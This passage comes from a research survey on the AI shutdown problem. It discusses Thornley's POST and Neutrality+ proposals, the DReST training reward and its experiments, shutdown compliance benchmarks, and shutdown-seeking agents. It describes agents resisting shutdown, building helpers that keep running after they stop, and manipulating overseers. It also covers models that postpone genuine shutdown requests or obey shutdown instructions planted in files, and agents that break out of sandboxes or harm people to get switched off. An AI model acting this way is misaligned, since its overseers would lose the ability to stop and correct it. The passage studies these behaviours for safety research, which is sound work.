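Thorstad objects more generally that an agent should often prefer a longer life because it can use the time to do good. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off not having paid. This reasoning fails because paying makes jail less likely. In his example, an agent in a small grid has two steps to collect coins, but can gain three more steps by moving onto a button. Ordinary training often produces an agent that always extends the game. A POST-agent extends it only some of the time, so its loss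 in coins grows without limit as coins are added to the longer route. With two lengths and an even chance of each, however, the loss never exceeds half of the best total. Under Neutrality+, the agent can lose a larger share, as the stealing example shows.

Before Thorstad's paper appeared, Thornley had discussed a similar argument about a driver who can pay $10 to protect a parked car. Whether the windscreen ends up intact or smashed, the driver would rather not have paid. Paying is still sensible, because the driver would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad's complaint is about its performance, and the agent's users may well prefer one trajectory length to the other.

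Retraining can reduce the loss case by case. Suppose that, in the running example, sending people a progress report uses 0.1 units and cuts the chance of early shutdown from 50% to 10%. Expected output rises from 3 to 3.7, and the report wouldn't count as interference. The Neutrality+ agent still doesn't write it, because writing it scores 1.9 + 3.9 = 5.8 and not writing it scores 6. Developers could train the agent to value reports directly, but they would have to do the same for every other legitimate way of gaining time. They can't train it to value the extra time itself without giving up POST.

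Thornley offers POST as insurance in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. Whether POST is worth what Thorstad calls its high safety tax depends on how likely that failure is.

### Helpers that outlast the agent

POST concerns the agent's own trajectory length, which leaves a gap if the agent can build other agents. Suppose the agent in the running example can spend 0.5 units on a helper that will finish the job even after people shut the agent down. If the agent's preferences count that later output, building the helper yields 3.5 units at both lengths and scores 7, more than the 6 for leaving the button alone. A helper that stops when the agent stops would score only 1.5 + 3.5 = 5, so the agent builds the helper that keeps running.

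In a forum comment, Thornley acknowledges that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create subagents. The agent would create them if doing so looked good enough given each possible length. He points out that the easiest way for an AI system to get help is to copy itself, and exact copies would be neutral too. To produce a capable helper that wasn't neutral, the agent would probably have to train it, and would then face its own alignment problem. People could also watch for such attempts more easily than for every possible form of resistance. This is reassuring about sophisticated helpers, but it doesn't rule out a simple program that keeps restarting a job, since such a program needn't be a copy of the agent.

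### Money pumps

An older objection to incomplete preferences is that someone could exploit an agent that has them. Suppose the fact-finding agent is due to have a long trajectory with 5 facts, and someone offers to exchange it for a short trajectory with 3 facts. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It may then accept a long trajectory with 4 facts in exchange for the short one, which leaves it with one fact fewer than it started with at the same length. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump. Designers worry that a capable agent would notice this weakness and fill in the missing preferences.

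Thornley answers with resolute choice, in which the agent plans a whole series of decisions and keeps to the plan. For example, it could plan never to accept an option worse than one it has already given up, and would then refuse the final exchange. Neutrality+ also limits the problem, because an agent that only faces same-length lotteries has complete preferences over them and never gets an offer to swap a certain long trajectory for a certain short one.

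A different money pump does apply to those lotteries, because the agent violates Independence. This axiom says that a preference between two lotteries shouldn't change when you mix each of them with the same third lottery. Thornley proves the violation with an example like this:

- X has an 80% chance of a short trajectory worth 1 and a 20% chance of a long one worth 6.
- Y has a 20% chance of a short trajectory worth 1 and an 80% chance of a long one worth 5.

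Y resembles resisting shutdown, since it gives up a unit at the longer length to make that length more likely. The agent prefers X, as it should. But suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the lottery it chose or a long trajectory worth only 1. Given a long trajectory, X is now worth about 1.83 on average and Y about 2.78, because Y makes the good long trajectory more common relative to the poor one. The agent therefore prefers Y before the toss. If the toss then gives it the lottery, it prefers X again, so a trader could charge it a little for each switch.

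Resolute choice would also protect the agent from this pump, but a resolute agent would keep Y and so resist shutdown. Thornley sees a similar danger, that such agents might change their own preferences to favour Y. He expects this to be difficult and to use up resources, and a neutral agent would do it in whatever way uses the fewest resources, which people would probably notice. So the defence against the first pump doesn't simply extend to the second. A designer would want an agent that keeps to its plans when exchanging options it doesn't rank, but abandons them when following them would mean resisting shutdown.

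### Managing the news

The same feature of Neutrality+ brings back the incentive to manage the news, because the agent judges an option by its results given each length and can improve those results by changing which cases end early. In Thornley's version, an agent will soon see a coin toss. After one result, it will keep running but earn nothing at the last step. After the other, people will probably stop it sooner, but it will earn $3 at that step if they don't. Before seeing the toss, it can build a robot that resists shutdown in the second case. The agent builds the robot because doing so raises the expected total given late shutdown from $2.50 to about $3.33 and leaves the total given earlier shutdown at $2.

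The coin and the mechanical arm from the 2015 paper can give a more extreme result. Thornley doesn't work out this case, but the figures follow from his formula. Suppose heads has a 10% chance and is worth 10, while tails is worth 0. If the agent just watches, the coin is unrelated to the time of shutdown. If it builds the arm, shutdown comes early after tails and late after heads.

| | Given early shutdown | Given late shutdown | Score |
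| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Build the arm | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The agent builds the arm, although the real average is 1 whether or not it does. It would build the arm even if this used up 3.9 units and lowered the real average to −2.9. With a fair coin, the two options tie at 10, so this agent would no longer give up anything for the arm, whereas the utility-indifferent agent would.

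Thornley agrees that Neutrality+ has this flaw but doubts that it will cause much trouble. The agent has to commit itself before it sees the coin, because after that, resisting shutdown would mean giving something up to change its trajectory length, which it refuses to do. Commitments also use up resources. If the robot in his example costs $1 to build, the agent no longer builds it. If a hidden robot costs $1 and an obvious one costs 50 cents, the agent prefers the obvious one, even if people are then almost certain to shut it down immediately.

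Some cases don't require a commitment. An agent might treat still running after it resists shutdown as evidence of its own power, and so expect to achieve much more. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that allows shutdown produces 1 unit if it is shut down early and 3 if it isn't, while an agent that resists produces 0 if it is shut down early and 10 if it isn't. If the agent gives the two outcomes equal weight, it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In his example, this raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown from 10% to 10.01%.

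Thornley expects that when a commitment takes few resources and is hard to detect, the agent will commit itself to shutting down immediately after all but the very best news. He calls this "fairly benign", which is right about safety, but it can make the agent much less useful. Suppose a job has a 10% chance of yielding 10 units and otherwise yields 2 if it runs to the end, and yields nothing if it stops early. If people rarely stop it, the agent produces about 2.8 units on average. A device that stops the agent whenever the job is going to yield only 2 raises the agent's score from 2.8 to 10, but reduces its real output to about 1. Thornley recommends making such devices use up enough resources to deter the agent, but this one would have to use up more than 3.6 units, which is more than the job yields on average.

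## 2024 to 2026: scoring and training usefulness with rewards

To train an agent, developers need a reward for it to learn from and a score that shows whether it learned the right thing. An agent can earn a high reward and still score badly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) tests for this on small grids, where the agent sees its reward but not a separate performance score for how well it did what its designers wanted. In the off-switch test, an agent can earn more reward by disabling a switch that would interrupt it, although its designers want it to leave the switch alone. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman et al., 2024) summarizes the results for two learning algorithms. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed the interruption, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts, while A2C, which adjusts the agent's policy more directly, learned to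 resist it.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search for a policy directly could be made safe. Thornley and colleagues propose a reward function for such methods. The reward function trains agents to satisfy POST, the condition that an agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. They also propose two scores for checking the trained agents.

### USEFULNESS and NEUTRALITY

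They write the names of both scores in capitals, to keep them apart from the everyday words. USEFULNESS is the share of the available reward that a policy collects on average, where "available" means available in a trajectory of the same length:

USEFULNESS = Σ P(*l*) × E[C | *l*] / max E[C | *l*]

Here P(*l*) is the probability that the policy leads to a trajectory of length *l*, and E[C | *l*] is the reward it collects on average when that happens. The maximum is the most that any policy could collect at that length. In the running example, the most is 2 units with early shutdown and 4 without:

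Leave: 0.5 × (2/2) + 0.5 × (4/4) = 1

Block: 0.1 × (1.5/2) + 0.9 × (3.5/4) = 0.8625

Blocking the button gives higher expected output, 3.3 against 3, but lower USEFULNESS. If the job is worth 20 units instead of 4, the USEFULNESS of blocking is about 0.95. Blocking can't score 1 if it loses any output at either length.

NEUTRALITY measures how unpredictable the trajectory length is, using a standard formula from information theory called Shannon entropy:

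NEUTRALITY = −Σ P(*l*) × log₂ P(*l*)

With two possible lengths, an agent that always ends up with the same one scores 0, and an agent that ends up with each half the time scores 1. A split of 10% to 90% scores 0.47. The maximum score is higher with more lengths, reaching 2 when there are four.

Both scores suit environments in which the agent alone decides how long its trajectory will be, but in the running example early shutdown depends partly on chance. Leaving the button alone scores 1 on NEUTRALITY and blocking it scores 0.47, but only because the chance of early shutdown starts at 50%. If it started at 10%, leaving the button alone would score 0.47, and the agent could raise its score to 1 by getting people to press the button more often. A high NEUTRALITY score is therefore evidence that the agent chose randomly in training, but not direct evidence that it will behave well around shutdown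 in use.

USEFULNESS has a similar limit. Its sum includes the probabilities of trajectory lengths, while Neutrality+, the condition that an agent ignores how its choices change those probabilities, leaves them out. The difference matters when an agent has to commit before it knows when shutdown will come. For example, the agent might have to choose between a long project, which yields 0 units if shutdown comes early and 5 otherwise, and a short one, which yields 3 units if shutdown comes early and 1 otherwise. As before, blocking the button cuts the chance of early shutdown from 50% to 10% and reduces any nonzero output by half a unit.

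| Choice | Neutrality+ score | USEFULNESS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long project, leave the button alone | 5 | 0.5 |
| Short project, leave the button alone | 4 | 0.6 |
| Long project, block the button | 4.5 | 0.81 |
| Short project, block the button | 3 | 0.17 |

An agent following Neutrality+ and an agent maximizing USEFULNESS would both start the long project, but only the second would block the button. Thornley and colleagues don't use the score this way, since the agent's actions determine the trajectory length in their experiments, but it would be a mistake to use USEFULNESS unchanged as a training target for agents in the wider world.

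### The DReST reward

Their reward function is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays through the same small environment many times in a row. In the *i*-th run of the series, it receives the following reward for collecting a coin of value *c*:

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. *N* is the number of earlier runs in the series of the same length as this one, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length.

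Dividing by *m* gives a perfect short run the same value as a perfect long one. The first factor then lowers the reward for lengths that have come up more often than their share, and raises it for lengths that have come up less often.

With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the exponent is 0 in the first run, so the agent gets the plain reward. In the second run, repeating the first length multiplies the reward by 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, and switching to the other length multiplies it by 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05. The penalty grows with repetition, so an agent that chose the same length in all 64 runs of a series would get less than 4% of the plain reward in the last one. If it collected every coin it could, its total for the series would be about 19, while an equally skilful agent that chose lengths at random would average about 67.

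An agent that could keep count of its choices could do better still by choosing the long trajectory 32 times and then the short one 32 times, for a total of about 102. But following a fixed plan isn't a lack of preference in Thornley's sense, so the agent must not see or remember which lengths it chose before. Every run then looks the same to it, and it can vary its choice only by choosing at random.

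Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected DReST reward over a series of two or more runs is maximally USEFUL and maximally NEUTRAL.

A series of two runs shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the agent chooses the longer trajectory. The second run repeats the length of the first with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is smallest when *p* is 0.5. Since repeating a length earns less reward than switching, choosing each length with probability 0.5 maximizes the expected total reward, at about 2.001 compared with 1.949 for an agent that always makes the same choice. Collecting fewer coins never increases the reward, because *c*/*m* is always multiplied by a positive factor.

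The theorem describes the best policies but doesn't guarantee that training will find one. It also rules out standard value-based methods such as Q-learning, which settle on the action with the highest estimated value and so can't learn to choose at random. Q-learning was the natural choice for safe interruptibility, but DReST needs a method that learns the probabilities of actions.

### The first gridworld agents

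Thornley and colleagues first tried DReST on a small grid with walls and three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. A run ends after four steps unless the agent walks over a button that adds four more. The best short run collects the coin worth 2, and the best long run presses the button and collects the coin worth 3. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default" agents rewarded only for the value of the coins they collected. All twenty learned by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when reward follows them, and stored their action probabilities in a table instead of using a neural network. Each agent trained for 131,072 runs.

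| | USEFULNESS | NEUTRALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default agents | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| DReST agents | 0.900 | 0.995 |

The default agents almost always pressed the button. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then usually collected the best coin for whichever length they had chosen. Their USEFULNESS was slightly lower than the default agents'.

The paper concludes that the "shutdownability tax", the extra training DReST agents need, is small. They became USEFUL about as quickly as the default agents, even though they have to repeat each environment many times, because they learn about both coins and trajectory lengths in each run.

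To calculate the reward, developers need *m*, the best result possible at each length, which they won't know for a realistic task. Thornley and colleagues therefore ran a test without dividing by *m*. One length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth anything from 0.01 to 100. NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 corresponds to choosing one of two lengths about 11% of the time. They argue that even this may be random enough, because someone who freely decides by flipping a biased coin still has no reason to give anything up to bias it further. If developers can't estimate *m* to within a factor of ten, they can lower λ, which strengthens the penalty for repetition. This leaves much more room for error than the constant reward for shutdown in the 2015 paper, which had to fall in a narrow range.

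Thornley and colleagues published this work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They trained a separate agent for every grid, so the results don't show whether an agent would behave the same way in an environment it wasn't trained in.

### Neural networks on new grids

The 2026 follow-up, *Towards shutdownable agents*, tests this. The researchers trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones, none of which was a rotated or reflected version of a training grid. They used A2C and PPO, another widely used algorithm, and trained five agents of each kind for 100 million steps.

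| | USEFULNESS on new grids | NEUTRALITY on new grids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, default reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

On grids they had not trained on, DReST agents scored about 11% higher than default agents on USEFULNESS with PPO and about 17% higher with A2C, which surprised the researchers. The default agents had scored higher on the training grids. The researchers suggest that choosing randomly keeps an agent from memorizing its training grids, much as other methods of adding randomness during training do.

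This may well be right, but a higher USEFULNESS score doesn't mean that the DReST agents collected more coin value. For example, a grid might have a coin worth 2 on the short run and 4 on the long one. A default agent that always takes the long run and collects an average of 3.2 has a USEFULNESS of 0.8 (3.2/4). A DReST agent that splits evenly between the two, always gets the short coin, and averages 2.8 on long runs has a USEFULNESS of 0.85 (the average of 2/2 and 2.8/4), although it collects an average of only 2.4. If long runs are harder to play perfectly than short ones, an agent gains USEFULNESS just by taking the short run more often. The main results don't compare total coin value, which would show whether the DReST agents collected more.

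### Language models

The April 2026 version of *Towards shutdownable agents* uses a different set-up for language models, presenting the choice in words. Each prompt describes a grid with two coins and a button that makes the run longer. The model picks one of five courses of action, such as pressing the button and taking the more valuable coin. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on 400 of these prompts and tested it on 1,000 others with larger coin values. After ordinary training, the model chose the best long run all 1,000 times. After DReST training, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never picked a worse option.

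A further test offered the model a way to resist shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Like blocking the button in the running example, this raised the expected reward but lowered the reward at each trajectory length. Over 100 prompts, models with ordinary training influenced the overseer 91% of the time and models with DReST training 47% of the time. The prompts had only two options, so a model that had learned to answer at random would have influenced the overseer about 50% of the time. This April test therefore can't distinguish random answering from a learned reluctance to give up reward for a longer run.

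A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, from mid-2026, redesigns most of this part of the study. It uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and replaces the coins with tasks such as writing a policy memo, which is scored from 0 to 10. The researchers trained each model on 2,048 prompts and tested it on 500 prompts about other kinds of task. They measured the probability the model gave each option instead of having it write an answer. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, whereas in April they had compared two kinds of training.

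| | April: Llama-3.2-3B | Mid-2026: Qwen3-8B | Mid-2026: Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEUTRALITY without DReST | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.709 |
| NEUTRALITY with DReST | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| USEFULNESS without DReST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 |
| USEFULNESS with DReST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Influencing shutdown, without DReST | 91% | 62% | 42% |
| Influencing shutdown, with DReST | 47% | 30% | 23% |

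The bottom two rows come from different tests, so the April figures and the later ones aren't directly comparable. One of the later prompts gives the model a 60% chance of shutdown after 60,000 steps, with a speech that would score 4, and a 40% chance of shutdown after 110,000 steps, with a speech that would score 9. The model can start a process that changes these chances to 30% and 70%, but this leaves less time for the speech, which then scores one point lower in either case. The expected score still rises from 6 to 6.5. An agent that satisfies Neutrality declines, because it never gives anything up to shift probability between shutdown times.

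In training, the models had chosen only between outcomes that were certain, so this tested whether random choice in training leads to Neutrality elsewhere. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. Random answering doesn't explain results so far below 50%. But Llama seems to have learned something cruder than Neutrality, because it also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its work at each length. An agent like that passes up good options without becoming safer.

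These figures proved unreliable. In October 2026 the researchers reported that the order of the answer options had driven part of their earlier language-model results, and they reran the experiments. They used four newer models, randomized the order of the options, let the models reason briefly before answering, and gave the comparison models the same amount of training with an ordinary reward. They also added a test in which paying to influence shutdown raised the expected score only slightly, typically by 0.4 points.

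| | Paid to influence shutdown, default | Paid, DReST | Paid for a small gain, default | Paid for a small gain, DReST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

After DReST training, USEFULNESS stayed at 0.99 or above for all four models, and NEUTRALITY ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. The training did affect shutdown behavior, but much less than it had seemed to. An agent that satisfied Neutrality would never pay, but on the main test the DReST models still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers.

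More random answers could explain some of the drop, but the researchers give reasons to think they don't explain all of it. When the gain was small, two of the models fell below 50%, and added randomness alone can't take a model from above 50% to below it. The models also kept making sensible choices in other cases. They influenced shutdown 95% to 100% of the time when this improved their work at at least one length without harming it at any other, and only 3% to 8% of the time when it also lowered the expected score.

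So far, models trained with DReST choose randomly between trajectory lengths when the outcomes are certain, but have moved only part of the way towards Neutrality when the outcomes are uncertain. All of these prompts are multiple-choice questions about imaginary tasks, so none of the models was doing work that a shutdown would have interrupted.

### What a perfect USEFULNESS score leaves out

In one of the grids in *Towards shutdownable agents*, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the default two steps, but it can reach a coin worth 4 only by pressing a button that gives it an extra step. Three quite different agents get the maximum USEFULNESS score on this grid.

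| Policy | Average coins | USEFULNESS | NEUTRALITY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the short run | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose each run half the time | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take the long run | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary agent collects 4 and a maximally NEUTRAL one averages 3, so the NEUTRAL agent gives up a quarter of what it could have collected. USEFULNESS doesn't measure this loss because it compares short runs only with other short runs. An agent that always stops at the first opportunity scores just as well if it does something worthwhile first.

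*Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that expected coins would better match what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But an agent would have to press the button every time to get the maximum score on that measure. It would then prefer longer trajectories to shorter ones, and a more capable agent with that preference might resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues say that training the agent never to press the button would be no better, because an agent that prefers shorter trajectories might misbehave on purpose to get people to shut it down.

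This is a good reason not to train agents on total coins, but a weaker reason to leave total coins out of the evaluation, where they would show how much performance the method gives up. USEFULNESS builds POST into its definition of good performance, so an agent can satisfy POST perfectly without losing any points. The score can therefore show that training has made an agent less competent, but not that POST itself makes the agent collect far fewer coins.

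Thorstad argues that this loss has no upper limit, because the longer run can hold any number of coins. If the short run is worth 2 and the long one is worth *x*, an ordinary agent collects *x* and a NEUTRAL agent averages (2 + *x*)/2. The loss is 1 when *x* is 4 and 49 when *x* is 100, while USEFULNESS stays at 1. With more than two lengths, a NEUTRAL agent can lose over half of what an ordinary agent collects. With ten equally likely lengths and nearly all the coins on the longest, it would lose almost 90%. Thorstad reads the researchers as compromising on the requirement that an agent pursue its goals competently.

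His calculation is correct, but it applies to agents that choose how long they will run. According to Thornley, deployed agents will face lotteries instead, and a neutral agent will then leave the odds alone. The loss is a different size in that case, but it still grows without limit as the job becomes more valuable. In the running example, if a job is worth *v* units when it runs to the end, leaving the button alone yields 1 + 0.5*v* on average and blocking it yields 0.9*v* − 0.3. The agent that leaves the button alone therefore gives up 0.4*v* − 1.3, which is 0.3 units for the 4-unit job and 6.7 for the 20-unit job.

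Whether that counts against the agent depends on what it gave up the units to avoid. Nobody wants an agent to earn 6.7 units by disabling its shutdown button. An agent must forgo those units to stay shutdownable, and any proposal that forbids interference has to accept the loss. Thorstad's complaint is stronger when running longer is harmless and people would welcome it. His grid is such a case, since the button there is an ordinary part of the game and pressing it doesn't override anyone's decision.

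The two sides also mean different things by "tax". Thornley and colleagues call the shutdownability tax small because DReST takes little extra training, while Thorstad calls the safety tax high because the trained agent achieves less, so both can be right. The researchers plan to train agents for Neutrality and measure how well they pursue their goals overall, without adjusting for trajectory length. Until someone does, the claim that such agents would be useful in the ordinary sense rests on Thornley's theoretical argument.

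### Do shutdown tests of language models measure performance?

Most recent experiments on shutdown and language models come from outside the debate about usefulness conditions and test only whether a model resists. Schlatter and colleagues, for instance, counted a model as resisting if it answered more maths problems after the shutdown warning, regardless of how well it answered them.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, describes the most extensive of the newer tests covered here. The researchers take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at some point, insert a request to shut down, and ask a model to respond. The recordings come from two collections of programming and command-line tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The model can stop, postpone,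 refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from its authorized operator. The researchers ran 63,000 such trials across seven models.

Their main measure is the share of responses that don't comply, so a model that stopped for any reason at all would get a perfect score. The share was lowest on SWE-bench Verified, at 0.8%, compared with 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The highest figure for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. If a model carries on working, the software records the command it tried to run, blocks it and ends the trial. The trial therefore can't show how good the model's work would have been.

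Persistence in finishing a task is part of what makes a coding agent useful, but it was also one reason models did not comply with shutdown requests. On SWE-chat, models put the task ahead of the request in about a quarter of non-compliant responses. In another case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

One part of the study comes closer to measuring both sides. Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests in the files and query results that a model reads during a task. These requests don't come from the operator, so a useful agent should ignore them and keep working. The table shows these trials alongside responses to genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2, also without a signature check.

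| Model | Genuine requests not followed | Planted requests obeyed, out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with almost all genuine shutdown requests, but it usually obeyed requests planted in its files too. Qwen never obeyed a planted request, but it ignored nearly half of the genuine ones. An operator would need both measures to choose between models. With the signature check in place, non-compliance with genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2 fell for every model except DeepSeek V4 Pro, to 11.7% for Qwen and to zero for Fable 5. So at least some of the apparent conflict between obedience and usefulness arose because models had no way to tell who was asking.

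Even this measures only whether a model keeps working when it should. As Biyani and colleagues point out, it also leaves out the behaviour that Neutrality is meant to prevent, since an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant. Of the language model experiments described so far, the programming test in *Corrigibility Transformation* comes closest to a joint measure, because it recorded both how often the models disabled their monitor and how often they achieved their assigned goal.

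## 2023 to 2026: useful work ranked below shutdown, or done in order to be shut down

An agent can do useful work even if the work is not its main aim. It might work because it wants to be shut down and people will switch it off in return. Or it might rank an ordinary job below a list of safety goals. Both approaches drop the requirement that the agent maximize U_N whenever the button is unpressed.

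### An agent that ends itself at once

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, an idealized agent that can learn any computable environment, and a simpler agent that knows its environment from the start. The probabilities such an agent assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing and acting. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of zero.

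Because death always has a value of zero, whether the agent seeks or avoids it depends on the sign of its other rewards. If they are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death. If they are all negative, it takes such an action as soon as it can. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change what these agents do, but here it can, because the value of death stays at zero.

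In the running example, if the job has two steps worth 2 units each and 5 is subtracted from the reward for each step, early shutdown totals −3 and finishing the job totals −6. Switching off before starting totals 0, so an agent that can switch itself off does no work. If only people can press the button, and there is a 50% chance that they press it early, leaving it alone averages −4.5. Giving up half a unit to raise that chance to 90% averages −3.8, so the agent gives up the half unit.

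An agent with no influence over when it stops works as hard as it did before the subtraction, because a step in which it produces 2 units earns −3 and an idle step earns −5. Later proposals rely on this kind of behaviour, in which the agent wants to shut down but is useful as long as it can't.

Martin and colleagues suggest that such an agent could serve as a tripwire because, once it became capable enough, it would destroy itself instead of improving further. They add that the agent would still be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a significant design problem.

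### What makes a shutdown-seeking agent work

Goldstein and Robinson give the AI the goal of shutting down and place it in what they call an unfriendly environment, which keeps it from shutting down until, ideally, it develops a dangerous capability. For example, the operators could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. The AI would have to do the tasks to reach the button unless it learned to hack the safe, in which case it would open the safe and switch itself off.

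They see shutdown as an unusually easy goal to train, since developers can reward an AI each time it presses a button. Utility indifference needs a precise balance between two goals, which they expect to be considerably harder to train. A shutdown goal is also less likely to lead to excess, because an AI that has shut down can't keep acting to make sure it has succeeded. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has them, so it may go on making and counting them indefinitely.

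*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes two ways to get work out of such a system. The operators can promise to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job, or they can give it a secondary objective to pursue if it fails to shut itself down.

When operators promise shutdown in return for work, usefulness becomes a fixed level of output that they choose. If they promise shutdown after 2 units, an agent that prefers to be shut down soon produces 2 units and has no reason to produce 4. The operators can ask for more, but the more they ask for, the stronger the agent's incentive to get the shutdown button pressed without doing the work.

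An agent whose task ranks below shutdown may spend all its time looking for a way to shut down. Conitzer calls this wasted effort, and thinks designers can make it best for the agent to try briefly, give up and get on with the task. That requires limiting how much the agent values shutdown. If shutdown is worth 1,000 units to the agent and an hour of work is worth 1, the agent should start working once another hour of trying has less than a 0.1% chance of success. If no amount of work could make up for a lost chance of shutdown, an agent that saw any such chance would never start working.

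### What happens when the agent can reach the button

Conitzer's design has two sandboxes, one inside the other, with a simple and reliable shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak so that any AI with a worrying capability can break out of it and press the button. If the designers are worried about unrestricted web access, they can set up a public website and release the AI from the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. If they are worried about manipulation, they can release the AI for solving puzzles about what people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating the operators.

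As the AI becomes more capable, it therefore goes from working to switching itself off. Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for this to prevent every dangerous AI. For each dangerous level of capability, there must be a lower level with four properties:

- Any AI at or above the lower level can break out of the inner sandbox.
- People will test an AI that lies between the two levels before they build anything stronger.
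- That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
- People will then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four conditions hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. The proof is only a few lines long, and Conitzer offers it mainly to show how much has to go right. After each shutdown, operators might strengthen the inner sandbox to get their worker back. A language model that had learned to complete every objective might delay shutdown until it had finished the secondary one.

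These conditions also limit how much useful work people can get. The lower level has to leave a safety margin, so some AIs above it shut down while they are still harmless, and people lose the work those AIs could have done safely. People may also lose important services if an AI that has run them for years suddenly finds an escape route. Conitzer therefore recommends escape routes that an AI either finds immediately or never finds.

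### Harm done in order to be switched off

An agent that can't reach its shutdown button may try to make people press it, as the 2015 agent does when the constant *c* is too high. Goldstein and Robinson raise two objections to this. The manipulation might hurt people, which would make the agent unsafe, or people might keep switching the agent off, which would make it not very useful.

"Shutdown-Seeking AI" argues that an AI that wants to be shut down fails in a way that lets people try again. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, the operators can turn it off and change its environment so that this no longer works. They might use a slow shutdown, which cuts the AI's computing power to almost nothing but delays the final switch-off. Suppose honest work leads to shutdown in ten days, while disturbing pictures make the operators press the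 button on the first day. If the slow shutdown then takes 30 days, honest work gets the AI shut down sooner.

This is a good answer for disturbing pictures, because the first failure does little damage, but it is much less convincing for an agent whose first attempt could be an attack on a power grid. A slow shutdown also works only if the operators keep to it, and an agent could arrange beforehand for some harm to continue until it is completely off.

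Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to test the process for building AI safely, and then deploying systems with other goals. This avoids the loss of usefulness, but they acknowledge that the deployed systems no longer have the tripwire.

Even an agent that can reach its button might do harm on the way. Conitzer worries that it could build other AIs to make sure it stays off, or reshape the world to make its plan more likely to succeed. An agent that wants only to press the button might find a way to do so without shutting down, then gather resources to keep pressing it, while one that wants only to shut down might do so by blowing up the world. Conitzer therefore suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting down by pressing the button, quickly and with little effect on anything else. Methods for penalizing side effects would help, though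 such a penalty is hard to specify precisely.

These proposals drop the third of the 2015 desiderata, that the agent must have no incentive to cause the button to be pressed. They also give up the fifth in its original form, because the agent pursues U_N only as a way to earn shutdown or as a second choice. The agent easily satisfies the first two, since it wants people to press the button, but that doesn't make it corrigible in general. Goldstein and Robinson concede that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

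### Separate terms for safety and for the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* keeps the third desideratum and ranks the task last among the agent's goals. The paper restates the second and third items of the 2015 list as prohibitions. Under its version of the fifth, the agent should behave as "a normal maximizer" of U_N when there is no shutdown.

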